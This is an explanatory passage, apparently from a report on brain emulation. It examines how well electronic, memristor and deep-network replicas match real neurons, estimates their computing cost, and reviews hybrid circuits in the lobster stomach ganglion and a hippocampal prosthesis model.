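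Baccus answered "maybe" when Open Philanthropy asked whether neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would take about as much computation to model as neurons in the retina. A cortical neuron can have tens of thousands of inputs, but his larger worry was feedback. Signals in the retina flow mostly one way, and a one-way network predicts them fairly well, but cortical regions constantly send signals back to one another. If this feedback makes the timing of spikes matter to within a millisecond or so, models like his, which average firing over ten milliseconds, would blur that timing. He expected a model could track timing without simulating the biophysics of each cell, but a good fit to the retina cannot show whether he is right.

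## Replicas of single neurons

Baccus's doubt about cortical neurons is hard to settle without specifying where a neuron's input begins. An experimenter can inject current into the cell body through a glass pipette and record the voltage there. The interface then has a single input, a current that varies over time. In a living brain, the same cell receives signals through thousands of synapses spread over its dendrites, and the current that reaches the cell body depends on how the dendrites process those signals.

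Suppose two synapses on the same branch each send one unit of current to the cell body when active alone, but a total of three units when active together, because each strengthens the other's effect. On separate branches, they would send a total of two. A replica that takes current as its input only has to respond correctly to one, two or three units, while a replica that takes synaptic inputs must also compute which of these amounts the cell body would receive.

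### Current into the cell body

Most replicas of the first kind descend from equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. A neuron's membrane contains channels that let particular ions through, and the voltage changes as the ions move:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = g_{Na}m^3h(E_{Na}-V) + g_K n^4(E_K-V) + g_L(E_L-V) + I$$

$V$ is the voltage, $C$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge and $I$ is the injected current. The other terms are a sodium current, a potassium current and a steady leak. Each $g$ is a maximum conductance, and each $E$ is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each moves towards a value that depends on the voltage, as in $dm/dt = (m_\infty(V)-m)/\tau_m(V)$. When $V$ rises far enough, $m$ rises quickly and sodium flows in, which raises $V$ further and starts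 a spike. More slowly, $h$ falls and shuts off the sodium, while $n$ rises and lets potassium out, which ends the spike.

In 1991 Misha Mahowald, who had worked on the silicon retina, and Rodney Douglas built an analogue chip that produces such currents physically. *A silicon neuron* (1991) explains that this is possible because similar physics underlies conductivity in silicon devices and in membranes. The chip ran in real time and used little power. Tech Monitor reported that a separate small circuit imitated each ion current, so engineers could in principle assemble almost any type of neuron. It also reported that each neuron took up less than 0.1 millimetres square. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* reproduces matching voltage traces, which were produced by injecting current into the cell body. They show that the chip can fire in the same style as a cortical neuron, but not how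 often its spikes would coincide with those of a particular cell.

In *Optimal solid state neurons* (2019), Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues tried to copy particular neurons. Using brain slices from young rats, they recorded from neurons in the hippocampus, which is involved in memory, and from brain stem neurons that help control breathing. They used drugs to block signals from other neurons, then injected 60 ten-second current patterns into each cell body. The patterns mixed sudden steps with chaotic oscillations to drive the cell's ion channels through their full range.

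The team then wrote equations for the transistors of a chip, similar in form to Hodgkin and Huxley's but with six currents for the hippocampal cell and five for the respiratory one. An optimisation program searched for the voltage thresholds, gate speeds and maximum currents that would best reproduce just under a second of recorded voltage. It minimised

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \left[V(t_i)-x_1(t_i)\right]^2 + u(t_i)^2,$$

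where $V$ is the recorded voltage, $x_1$ is the model's voltage, and $u$ controls a temporary correction that pulls the model towards the recording. In a successful search, $u$ shrinks to almost nothing. The researchers then fixed the parameters and used the equations to predict the cell's response to other currents. Nogaret, Meliza and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Construction of Predictive Neuron Models*, had already applied this kind of fitting to zebra finch neurons, with nine currents and 20 to 50 test patterns per model.

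Abu-Hassan and colleagues report 94 to 97 per cent agreement with the living cells. They calculate agreement as 100 per cent minus the root-mean-square voltage error, taken as a percentage of the cell's full voltage range of 145 millivolts. A replica can score well on this measure while getting the spikes wrong, because a neuron spends little of its time spiking. Suppose a cell fires ten times a second, and each spike is a triangular pulse 100 millivolts high and two milliseconds wide. A replica that matched the voltage perfectly between spikes but never fired would have a root-mean-square error of about 8 millivolts and would score 94 per cent.

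The paper also reports how well the spikes coincided, with scores of 29 and 43 per cent in two tests of the hippocampal model and 71 and 56 per cent in two tests of the respiratory model. When the team fitted a simpler, three-current version to a Hodgkin-Huxley simulation instead of a living cell, the scores were 97 and 91 per cent in two tests. The fitting method evidently works well when the model's equations have roughly the right form for the target. Living cells may have mechanisms that the equations leave out, and their spike times also vary by chance. Without a noise ceiling for these current patterns, it is hard to say whether 43 per cent is a poor match or a fairly good one.

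These comparisons with living cells tested only the fitted equations. The evidence that a chip would behave the same way came from a separate experiment on a chip with three currents. The equations closely predicted its voltage, and fitting them to that voltage recovered the best-constrained of the chip's settings to within 4 per cent.

Abu-Hassan and colleagues treated the cell as a single compartment, with the dendrites as passive cables, and omitted channels found mainly in the dendrites. They acknowledge that a neuron in a living animal receives most of its signals through dendrites, which can generate their own spikes, and that a replica that received signals this way would need a second compartment.

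### Input through the dendrites

Real dendrites can do more than add up weighted inputs. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes dendritic spikes that are largest when the stimulus just reaches threshold and smaller when it is stronger. If either of two inputs can reach the threshold alone, such a dendrite can respond strongly to one input and weakly to both together. This is the "exclusive or" function, which no weighted sum with a single threshold can compute, because if each weighted input alone exceeds a positive threshold, their sum must exceed it too.

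In 2003, Poirazi and Mel found that a two-layer network could predict the average firing rate of a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory type in the cortex. One layer corresponded to the dendrites and the other to the cell body. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) instead tried to predict each spike to the millisecond.

The network was trained to replicate a computer simulation of a neuron, because training required a complete record of the signals at every synapse, which nobody can obtain from a living cell. The simulation reproduced the shape of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, divided into short compartments with equations for the currents in each.

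The researchers first tried their method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model that adds up its inputs while the total leaks away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit matched the neuron almost perfectly, using the activity of 100 synapses over the previous 80 milliseconds. The unit gave exponentially less weight to older inputs, and the researchers could read the neuron's leak rate from the weights.

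The layer 5 cell was much harder to replicate. Even large fully connected networks failed, but a convolutional network whose filters slide along time worked, with seven layers of 128 channels each. It explained 94.6 per cent of the variance in the voltage at the cell body, with a root-mean-square error of 0.71 millivolts. Given a random millisecond with a spike and a random millisecond without one, it had a 0.9911 probability of rating the first as more likely to contain a spike.

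Even with a score that high, the network can predict many false spikes, because silent milliseconds are so common. In the integrate-and-fire test, Beniaguev and colleagues turned ratings into spikes using a cut-off that counted 0.2 per cent of silent milliseconds as spikes. For a cell that fires once a second, this would mean about two false spikes for every real one. Some of these might be real spikes predicted a millisecond or two early or late, which a looser tolerance would accept.

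Beniaguev and colleagues attribute most of the cell's complexity to NMDA receptors, one of the two kinds of receptor at the model's excitatory synapses. AMPA receptors, the other kind, let current through regardless of the local voltage. The current through an NMDA receptor depends on the voltage of the surrounding membrane, and therefore on the activity of neighbouring synapses. It lasts long enough for inputs tens of milliseconds apart to interact. A network that copies the cell has to represent which synapses were active together, where and in what order.

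*Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that performance had almost levelled off at four layers, so seven is not a sharp minimum. This gives some support to Marblestone's question about how exhaustively anyone had searched for a smaller network. However, the paper's four-layer network is larger, with 31 million adjustable parameters compared with 9.2 million in the seven-layer original. The paper attributes the larger size mainly to its finer time step of 0.2 milliseconds.

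*In the Spotlight*, a summary from ELSC, the Hebrew University's brain sciences centre, reports that the matching network has about 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons. It describes this as potential complexity and does not say how much of it the brain uses. The training inputs were random patterns, and real inputs might use only part of what the cell can do. If so, a smaller network could match the cell in its normal work.

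### The computing cost of one neuron

The figures that people usually quote for simpler models come from Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*. As Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, reports them, the Hodgkin-Huxley equations take about 1,200 FLOPs per simulated millisecond for each compartment, and Izhikevich's own model takes 13. His model replaces the separate ion currents with two equations:

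$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 0.04v^2+5v+140-u+I, \qquad \frac{du}{dt}=a(bv-u)$$

Here $v$ is the voltage in millivolts, and $u$ is a recovery variable that pulls $v$ back down. When $v$ reaches 30, the program records a spike, resets $v$ to $c$ and adds $d$ to $u$. Different values of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ produce different firing patterns. A blog post, *Simple Model of Spiking Neurons*, also gives a figure of 5 FLOPs for an integrate-and-fire neuron.

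We can estimate how much computation the deep network needs from its 9.2 million parameters. If a program stores its earlier results, it uses each parameter about once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition. That makes about 18 million FLOPs per millisecond. A program could avoid some of these operations by skipping silent synapses.

| Replica | Input | FLOPs per simulated millisecond | FLOP/s for one neuron |
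|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | One current | 5 | $5\times10^3$ |
| Izhikevich's model | One current | 13 | $1.3\times10^4$ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | One current | 1,200 | $1.2\times10^6$ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, a compartment for each of 8,000 synapses | Synapses | $9.6\times10^6$ | $9.6\times10^9$ |
| Seven-layer network | Synapses | $1.8\times10^7$ | $1.8\times10^{10}$ |

The seven-layer network needs the most computation of these replicas, more than a million times as much as Izhikevich's model. For a brain of 86 billion neurons, Izhikevich's model would need about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s and the network about $1.6\times10^{21}$ FLOP/s. Most of that gap comes from the choice of interface and tolerance, because the models that need little computation take as input a current that the dendrites have already computed.

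The gap between 1,200 and 13 FLOPs may not be real. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020) note that researchers had widely accepted for more than a decade that Izhikevich's model takes less computation than Hodgkin and Huxley's. But the computation needed to simulate a millisecond depends on the number of steps as well as the FLOPs per step, and a simple equation may need very small steps to be accurate. If Izhikevich's model needed a hundred times as many steps, its 13 FLOPs would become 1,300. Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, worked out the step sizes needed for accurate solutions and concluded that the two models take about the same amount of computation.

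Operation counts can also be a poor guide to running time. Beniaguev and colleagues say their network runs several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation it copies. Yet at 1,200 FLOPs per compartment, a simulation with 1,000 compartments would need only 1.2 million FLOPs per millisecond, far fewer than the network needs. This is probably partly because graphics processors can perform many of a network's operations at once, whereas a program that solves differential equations must take its small steps in order. The 1,200 figure also excludes the extra channels and synapses of a detailed simulation.

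Sandberg compares the computation needed to model every synapse with a physical limit. Erasing one bit takes at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. He calculates that the brain's 20 watts would allow only 16.6 erasures per operation in a Hodgkin-Huxley simulation of every synapse. He takes the minimum energy at body temperature to be $1.3\times10^{-21}$ joules, but the formula gives about $3\times10^{-21}$, which reduces the figure to about seven erasures per operation. A conventional computer that erased more than this could not run the simulation on 20 watts.

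Changing the test domain can change the cell's properties. *Glutamate-Bound NMDARs Arising from In Vivo-like Network Activity Extend Spatio-temporal Integration* explains that a cortical neuron in a living brain receives constant synaptic input, which changes its electrical properties. Abu-Hassan and colleagues blocked synaptic input, so their parameters describe cells in an unusually quiet state.

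The number of "neurons" on a chip is almost meaningless unless "neuron" is defined. *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors*, a review of brain-inspired hardware, describes systems that imitate ion channels and another, DeepSouth, that represents the cortex with billions of simple integrate-and-fire neurons.

### Memristor neurons

Some recent artificial neurons use memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. In a diffusive memristor, a voltage drives clusters of silver atoms through a thin layer of silicon oxide until they form a conducting bridge between two electrodes. The bridge then breaks, and the process can start again. With a resistor and a capacitor attached, the device turns a steady voltage into a series of current spikes. The timing of the spikes is partly random because the silver moves randomly.

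Midya, Pawar and colleagues (2025) call their device a "transneuron" because changing its voltage, temperature or circuit values changes its firing pattern. In *Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex*, they compared it with neurons in three areas of the macaque cortex: the middle temporal area, which processes visual motion; the parietal reach region, which plans arm movements; and the premotor cortex, which prepares movements.

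The comparison used two measures of irregularity. If $\Delta_n$ is the $n$th interval between spikes, they are

$$CV_1 = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } \Delta_n}{\text{mean of } \Delta_n}, \qquad CV_2 = \text{mean of } \frac{2|\Delta_{n+1}-\Delta_n|}{\Delta_{n+1}+\Delta_n}.$$

$CV_1$ measures how much the intervals between spikes vary over the whole recording, and $CV_2$ measures how much each interval tends to differ from the next. Both are zero when the spikes are evenly spaced. Midya and colleagues plotted each biological neuron by its $CV_1$ and $CV_2$, then drew the smallest convex outline around the points that their devices had reached at various settings. All the middle temporal and premotor neurons fell inside the outline, along with about 70 per cent of the parietal neurons.

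Loughborough University's press release, *Scientists create artificial neuron that can mimic different parts of the brain*, reports "70-100% accuracy" in reproducing all three kinds of activity, where the percentages are the shares of neurons inside the outline. They do not measure how often the device fired when a neuron did. Firing rate does not affect the two measures either, since halving every interval leaves both unchanged. A Geiger counter's clicks are independent of one another, so it scores about 1 on both, close to the 1.01 and 1.05 of the simulated device that Midya and colleagues use to illustrate middle temporal firing. The inputs also differed, since the monkeys were performing visual or reaching tasks while the devices received a constant voltage.

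Another of their experiments comes closer to comparing input-output functions. When they applied an oscillating voltage, the device fired most at one particular period. In simulations, this preferred period shortened as the oscillation grew stronger, much as a middle temporal neuron's preferred period shortens when a moving pattern has higher contrast. The tuning was similar, but the timescales differed. The visual patterns changed much more slowly than the neurons fired, whereas the device responded best to oscillations close to its own firing rate.

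Joshua Yang, a co-author of the transneuron paper, also led work on a diffusive memristor neuron at the University of Southern California. According to USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* (2025), the neuron needs the space of one transistor, while conventional designs use tens to hundreds. Yang argues that its silver ions move by physics very similar to that of ions in the brain, though he notes that silver is not readily compatible with conventional chip manufacturing. Similar physics and small size are useful for building large systems, but a device with both can still respond differently from any particular neuron.

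Energy figures are just as hard to compare. *Low-Power Memristor for Neuromorphic Computing* describes a single-memristor neuron that uses 10 femtojoules per spike. Abu-Hassan and colleagues report 579 picojoules for their respiratory neuron, nearly 60,000 times as much, and Sandberg cites an estimate of about 100 picojoules for a spike in the brain. The memristor only integrates its input, leaks and fires at a threshold, while the respiratory neuron's circuit models several ion currents. A biological spike also travels along an axon.

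### Learning, growth, chemistry and metabolism

All these replicas imitate a neuron over a short period. Midya and colleagues explicitly exclude changes in synaptic strength, the usual basis for learning. Abu-Hassan and colleagues fitted their respiratory model to cells from rats one to three days old, and such young cells may have a different mix of channels a few weeks later. The deep network does not grow branches or form new synapses, so if the living cell did either, the network would need new inputs and more training.

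Chemical signals are largely missing from the interfaces. For example, the hippocampal model includes a potassium current, the M-current, that the neuromodulator acetylcholine can reduce in a living cell. The model has a fixed value for this current and no input for acetylcholine. Adding one might take little extra computation, but researchers would need recordings at many concentrations to know what it should do. Some devices do respond to chemicals. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* mentions a 2020 experiment in which Keene and colleagues connected an organic device to dopamine-releasing cells, and the dopamine changed the strength of the connection. That device replicated a synapse, but a whole neuron responds to many such substances.

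Metabolism affects a neuron's outputs. Sandberg cites an estimate that the brain would exceed its normal energy use if its neurons averaged more than 3.1 spikes per second. A chip with a reliable power supply has no such limit and keeps working when blood sugar or oxygen runs low, so a replica meant to match a neuron deprived of either would have to reproduce the neuron's failure.

These studies also used inputs chosen in advance, whereas a neuron in a living circuit influences the cells that send it signals.

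## Electronic neurons in the stomach circuit of lobsters and crabs

To test whether a replica can cope with this, experimenters have to connect it in a closed loop, so that its outputs affect its later inputs. Several groups have done so in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of lobsters and crabs. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) describes two of the ganglion's rhythms. The slow gastric mill rhythm moves teeth inside the stomach, and the faster pyloric rhythm pumps shredded food out.

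Fourteen neurons produce the pyloric rhythm in the California spiny lobster, and biologists know how they connect. One anterior burster (AB) neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons form a pacemaker. Electrical junctions join the three, so they fire in bursts together. Each burst inhibits the single lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and the eight pyloric (PY) neurons. When the burst ends, LP recovers first and fires, the PY neurons follow, and the next pacemaker burst silences them all. LP also has some influence over the pacemaker because it inhibits the PD neurons. A cycle takes about a second. According to *Reliability and robustness of oscillations in some slow-fast chaotic systems* (2022), a working rhythm depends on the order of firing, the relative timing of the bursts and the fraction of the cycle each neuron spends firing.

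The ganglion can keep producing this rhythm after experimenters dissect it out and pin it in a dish, where they can identify individual neurons and put electrodes into them. But it is not quite self-sufficient. *Long-Term Neuromodulatory Regulation of a Motor Pattern–Generating Network* (2002) reports that the spiny lobster's pyloric neurons stop bursting when experimenters cut the nerve that carries modulatory signals from other ganglia.

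### A model neuron beside a living one

In work published in 1993, Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues, in *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, connected a computer model of LP to a living pyloric circuit. The model had five ion currents and a leak, in equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's, and the team based it on measurements from crabs. Every 0.7 milliseconds, a signal-processing board in a desktop Macintosh read the voltage of a living PD neuron, updated the model, and worked out what current a synapse from LP would have produced in the PD neuron. An electrode then injected that current. Later experiments used the formula

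$$I_{syn} = g\,S(t)\,\big(V_{rev} - V_{post}\big)$$

Here $g$ is the synapse's maximum strength, and $S(t)$ ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the sending neuron's voltage. $V_{post}$ is the receiving neuron's voltage, and $V_{rev}$ is the voltage at which the current stops, about −80 millivolts for an inhibitory synapse. At such a synapse, the same signal therefore produces three times as much current in a neuron at −50 millivolts as in one at −70.

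The living LP neuron stayed in the circuit throughout. Renaud-LeMasson and colleagues adjusted the model until it fired at the same point in the cycle as the living neuron, so the match in timing was not a prediction. When they then strengthened one of the model's ion currents, the model fired more spikes per burst, which delayed the PD neuron's next burst and lengthened the cycle. An error in a replica's currents would spread through the circuit in the same way and change the replica's own inputs about a second later.

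The system handled 10 to 15 differential equations. Updating 15 equations every 0.7 milliseconds makes about 21,000 updates a second. I assume each update takes 50 operations, which gives a rough total of $10^6$ FLOP/s. That is close to the figure for a single Hodgkin-Huxley compartment, as we would expect for a model with no separate dendrites.

*Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, by Pinto, Varona and colleagues, describes how Gwendal Le Masson's group went on to replace living neurons with a model that had three compartments and eight kinds of ion channel. The model replaced an LP, PD or PY neuron at various times and accurately reproduced many aspects of the rhythm. In *Analog circuits emulating biological neurons in real-time experiments*, Laflaquiere, Le Masson and colleagues (1997) connected living neurons to an analogue circuit that modelled a neuron from the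 lobster's ganglion. The method also works with mammalian neurons. *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering* describes a later circuit in which Le Masson and colleagues connected living cells from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, to digital and analogue model neurons.

### Replacing the pacemaker neuron

A team at the University of California, San Diego, led by Henry Abarbanel, Misha Rabinovich and Allen Selverston, tried a much simpler replica. Abarbanel and Selverston (2000), in *Physics and Medicine*, explain that when they analysed the voltages of pyloric neurons isolated from the rest of the circuit, three or four variables were typically enough to describe them. The team therefore used three equations, adapted from a model by Hindmarsh and Rose:

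$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ay+bx^2-cx^3-dz+I, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=e-fx^2-y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=\mu\big(S(x+h)-z\big)$$

The variable $x$ is the voltage, $y$ represents the fast ion currents and $z$ a slow one. $I$ is a steady input current, and the remaining letters are constants. Because $\mu$ is small, about 0.002 in a later version, $z$ changes slowly. It rises while the neuron fires, and because it has a minus sign in the first equation, it eventually lowers the voltage and ends the burst. It then falls until another burst can start. None of these variables corresponds to a particular ion channel.

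The engineers built an analogue circuit whose voltages obeyed the equations. The parts cost $7.50, according to an announcement by UCSD (1999). The team then removed key living neurons from the stomach circuit. The remaining neurons fired irregularly, producing signals that the stomach muscles could not have used. When the team connected the electronic neuron, the regular rhythm came back.

*Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (Szucs, Varona and colleagues, 2000) reports the experiments. Pinto and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, say that the electronic neuron replaced AB in its interaction with an isolated pair of PD neurons. An artificial electrical junction connected the electronic neuron to the PD neurons. It measured the voltage difference between two neurons, then injected a proportional current into one and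 an equal and opposite current into the other.

This is the clearest case of an artificial neuron replacing a missing one in a working circuit, but it is hard to say how closely the replica matched AB. Abarbanel and Selverston show a sample of the recorded traces and give no numerical comparison with the original rhythm. The interface was also incomplete. In an intact circuit, AB exchanges current with the PD neurons and inhibits LP and the PY neurons through chemical synapses, but an experiment with an isolated pair of PD neurons tests only the exchange of current.

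Pinto and colleagues also added a fourth, even slower variable and coupled the new electronic neuron to a living PD neuron, with the living AB still present. The two fired independently until the researchers connected them. With normal coupling, their bursts coincided but their individual spikes did not. With the coupling reversed, the bursts alternated. Pairs of living neurons and pairs of electronic neurons behave in much the same way. Matching bursts may be enough for the stomach to work, since burst timing determines when its muscles contract and relax, but this is a looser match than the spike-by-spike comparisons used for single neurons.

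Pinto and colleagues also passed the electronic neuron's output through an adjustable amplifier, which stretched or shrank parts of the waveform to resemble that of the particular cell they were working with. Reyes-Sánchez, Elices and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic calibration for hybrid circuits of living and artificial neurons*, note that calibrating by hand in this way is slow and risks damaging preparations that survive only a limited time.

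The San Diego team planned to replace the other neurons one by one. *A network of electronic neural oscillators reproduces the dynamics* (Denker, Szucs and colleagues, 2005) later compared a network of three electronic neurons with the living pacemaker group under a periodic external signal. This test domain was wider than the undisturbed rhythm, because the network had to respond to a disturbance as the living cells did.

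### How much a restored rhythm proves

Pyloric neurons fire irregularly when isolated. *Reliable circuits from irregular neurons* (Selverston, 2000) reports that an isolated LP neuron fires chaotically, but settles into a regular pattern if it receives periodic pulses of negative current or an inhibitory connection from another neuron. The circuit thus makes its own neurons fire regularly. The living neurons may regularize an electronic replica in the same way, which makes a working replica easier to build but also makes a restored rhythm weaker evidence that the replica responds as the original neuron did.

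*Intrinsic noise reveals the stability of a neuronal network* (Reyes, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a circuit can lose without becoming unstable. It reanalyzes recordings from 11 spiny lobsters in which experimenters had injected current to cancel or reverse the effect of LP on the PD neurons. The LP-to-PD synapse is one of the circuit's strongest, and the only chemical synapse from the other pyloric neurons back to the pacemaker.

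For each cycle, Reyes and colleagues noted its length, the end of the LP burst, and the start and end of the PD burst, all timed from LP's first spike. They then measured how far these four numbers differed from their averages, and estimated how the deviations in one cycle, $\delta_n$, carried over into the next:

$$\delta_{n+1} = J\,\delta_n$$

The eigenvalues of the matrix $J$ give the factors by which deviations shrink or grow from one cycle to the next. If the largest is 0.9, a disturbance takes about seven cycles to halve. If it is above 1, disturbances grow and the rhythm is unstable. All 55 estimates lay between 0.45 and 0.9, with no trend as the synapse weakened. The evidence is inconclusive for 13 recordings, where the 95 per cent confidence interval extended above 1.

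An LP replica with no working connection to the pacemaker could therefore pass a test that checked only whether the rhythm was stable. Reyes and colleagues suspect that the synapse fine-tunes the relative timing of LP and PD. If so, a test that measured this timing might detect the missing connection.

The living neurons in a hybrid circuit can also adapt. Prinz and Marder, in *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, added an extra model neuron to the lobster's pyloric circuit, which slowed the rhythm. Over the following hours, the living neurons responded by speeding up. If a hybrid circuit runs at the right speed after several hours, that may be partly because the living neurons have adapted.

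### Different circuits, the same rhythm

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely a circuit's parameters have to be set to produce a normal pyloric rhythm. They simplified the circuit to three model neurons, one for the pacemaker group, one for LP and one for all the PY neurons, with seven synapses between them. They chose five versions of the first two neurons and six of the third. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths and the other three any of six, from no connection to one strong enough to dominate the receiving cell. They simulated every combination:

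$$\underbrace{5 \times 5 \times 6}_{\text{neurons}} \times \underbrace{5^4 \times 6^3}_{\text{synapses}} = 20{,}250{,}000\ \text{circuits}$$

About 20 per cent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, including the length of the cycle and the duration and relative timing of each burst. A circuit passed if every measure fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. In all, 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2 per cent of the total, and they included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could take any strength in the range, but the synapse from LP to PY had to be weak in nearly every successful circuit.

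The tolerance was generous, allowing cycles from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds, but a stricter standard gave a similar result. Prinz and colleagues picked three successful circuits, with fast, medium and slow rhythms, and looked for others within 10 per cent of each on all 15 measures. They found 207 to 633 circuits in each group, and most of the synapse strengths still varied across the whole range.

Someone building an artificial pyloric circuit therefore doesn't have to find the exact parameters of any particular lobster, but does need a combination that works, and 98 per cent of the simulated circuits didn't work. Living animals also seem to vary. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports two- to sixfold variation in many of the parameters that matter to the circuit. *Consistent Dynamics Suggests Tight Regulation of Biophysical Parameters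 in a Small Network* (Szűcs and Selverston) argues instead that the parameters are tightly controlled.

*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a more recent modelling study, starts from 100 model circuits with similar rhythms but very different parameters, then randomly changes either the ion currents within the neurons or the strengths of the synapses. The models differed in how much change they could withstand, but all 100 were more sensitive to changes in the ion currents. This may be partly because each model has 27 ion-current strengths to change and only seven synapses. Still, the result suggests that a builder should take at least as much care with the neurons as with the connections between them.

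### Similar circuits under stress

Two circuits with the same rhythm but different parameters can respond differently when conditions change. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, bathed 15 crab ganglia in saline and changed its pH every 15 minutes, from the normal 7.8 down to 5.5 and up to 10.4. The rhythm generally survived between 6.1 and 8.8, even though pH changes in that range affect many ion channels. At the extremes, the animals differed. For example, two ganglia both became weak or silent at pH 5.5, but at 10.4 one had a slow, weak rhythm and the other a strong one.

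Haley and colleagues also used a drug to block most of the synapses onto the PD and LP neurons. In the example they show, the PD neuron lost most of its slow voltage wave at pH 6.7, although complete circuits generally kept their rhythm at that pH. A test that checks only the rhythm of the whole circuit can therefore miss large changes in a component.

A change in conditions can alter which rhythm a neuron takes part in. In 10 of the 15 ganglia, activity resembling the gastric mill rhythm appeared at pH 8.8 or above. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* describes the lateral gastric neuron, which can fire in time with the pyloric rhythm and then switch to the gastric mill rhythm. A replica of this neuron could match it perfectly during the pyloric rhythm but fail as soon as the gastric mill rhythm began.

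A crab foraging near the shore can experience temperature changes of 10 °C in a day. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* reports that the pyloric circuit works normally from 7 to 27 °C. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range* explains that the rhythm speeds up as the ganglion warms, while each neuron still fires at the same fraction of the cycle. If LP starts half a second into a one-second cycle, for example, it has to start after a quarter of a second when warming shortens the cycle to half a second. A replica that always waited half a second would work in the cold, but in the warm it would fire during the next pacemaker burst. The San Diego equations have no input for temperature, so the electronic neuron could keep up with its living neighbours only as far as their signals sped it up.

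The circuit's resistance to heat also depends on signals from other ganglia. *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits* reports that the gastric mill rhythm is much less robust when the ganglion is heated but the ganglia that send it signals are not. Prinz and colleagues expected fewer of their model circuits to pass if the circuits also had to behave correctly under various neuromodulators.

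A wider test domain would therefore rule out many replicas that pass in normal conditions, but success under one kind of stress may not predict success under another. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* says it is still unclear whether extremes of temperature, acidity and other conditions disrupt the rhythm in the same way. The response to a drug can also depend on a circuit's wiring. Neuroscience News reports that researchers used curare to block the synapses of corresponding neurons in two sea slug species with different swimming circuits. The bursts became longer in one species and stopped in the other. Artificial synapses restored the original rhythm in both.

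If a replica only has to let a crab digest its food, it can fail at pH 5.5, since some healthy crabs' circuits also fail there. But to replicate one particular crab's circuit, it must fail under the same conditions as that circuit, and recordings of the circuit's normal rhythm may not be enough to identify those conditions.

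## Devices that stand in for parts of the hippocampus and cerebellum

Experimenters can identify individual neurons in a crab's stomach circuit and choose which one to replace. They can't do this in the hippocampus, a structure on each side of the mammalian brain that forms new memories of events. It contains millions of cells, and an electrode array reaches very few of them, so a replica there has to work with a small sample of the region's signals.

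Theodore Berger, Dong Song, Robert Hampson, Sam Deadwyler and their colleagues at the University of Southern California and Wake Forest have worked on such a replica since the early 2000s. Their device records spikes from neurons in area CA3 of the hippocampus, calculates which spikes these would trigger in the next area, CA1, and stimulates CA1 in that pattern. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* (2014) describes the aim as bypassing damaged tissue by translating the signals upstream of it into the appropriate downstream signals.

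Success could mean that the model predicts CA1's spikes, that stimulation improves memory in a brain whose hippocampus still works, or that the device does the job of lost tissue. The evidence for the last is much weaker than for the other two.

### Predicting CA1's spikes

The model gives each recorded CA1 neuron a hidden voltage $v$ and a threshold $\theta$. In simplified form,

$$v(t) = u(t) + a(t) + \varepsilon(t), \qquad y(t) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v(t) \ge \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

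where $y(t)$ is 1 if the neuron fires in time step $t$. The term $u$ is the effect of the recorded CA3 neurons, $a$ is the after-effect of the CA1 neuron's own earlier spikes, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, which also has to cover every input that the electrodes miss. The first two terms are

$$u(t) = k_0 + \sum_{n,\tau} k_n(\tau)\,x_n(t-\tau) + \sum_{n,m}\sum_{\tau,\tau'} k_{nm}(\tau,\tau')\,x_n(t-\tau)\,x_m(t-\tau'), \qquad a(t) = \sum_{\tau \ge 1} h(\tau)\,y(t-\tau).$$

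Here $x_n(t)$ is 1 if the $n$th CA3 neuron fires at time $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The constant $k_0$ sets a resting level, and $k_n(\tau)$ is the effect of a single spike $\tau$ steps later. The coefficient $k_{nm}(\tau,\tau')$ is the extra effect of a pair of spikes, beyond the sum of their separate effects. This term makes the model nonlinear. The function $h$ can make the CA1 neuron less likely to fire again just after a spike. Researchers fit a separate set of coefficients for each CA1 neuron, which is why they call the model "multi-input, multi-output", or MIMO.

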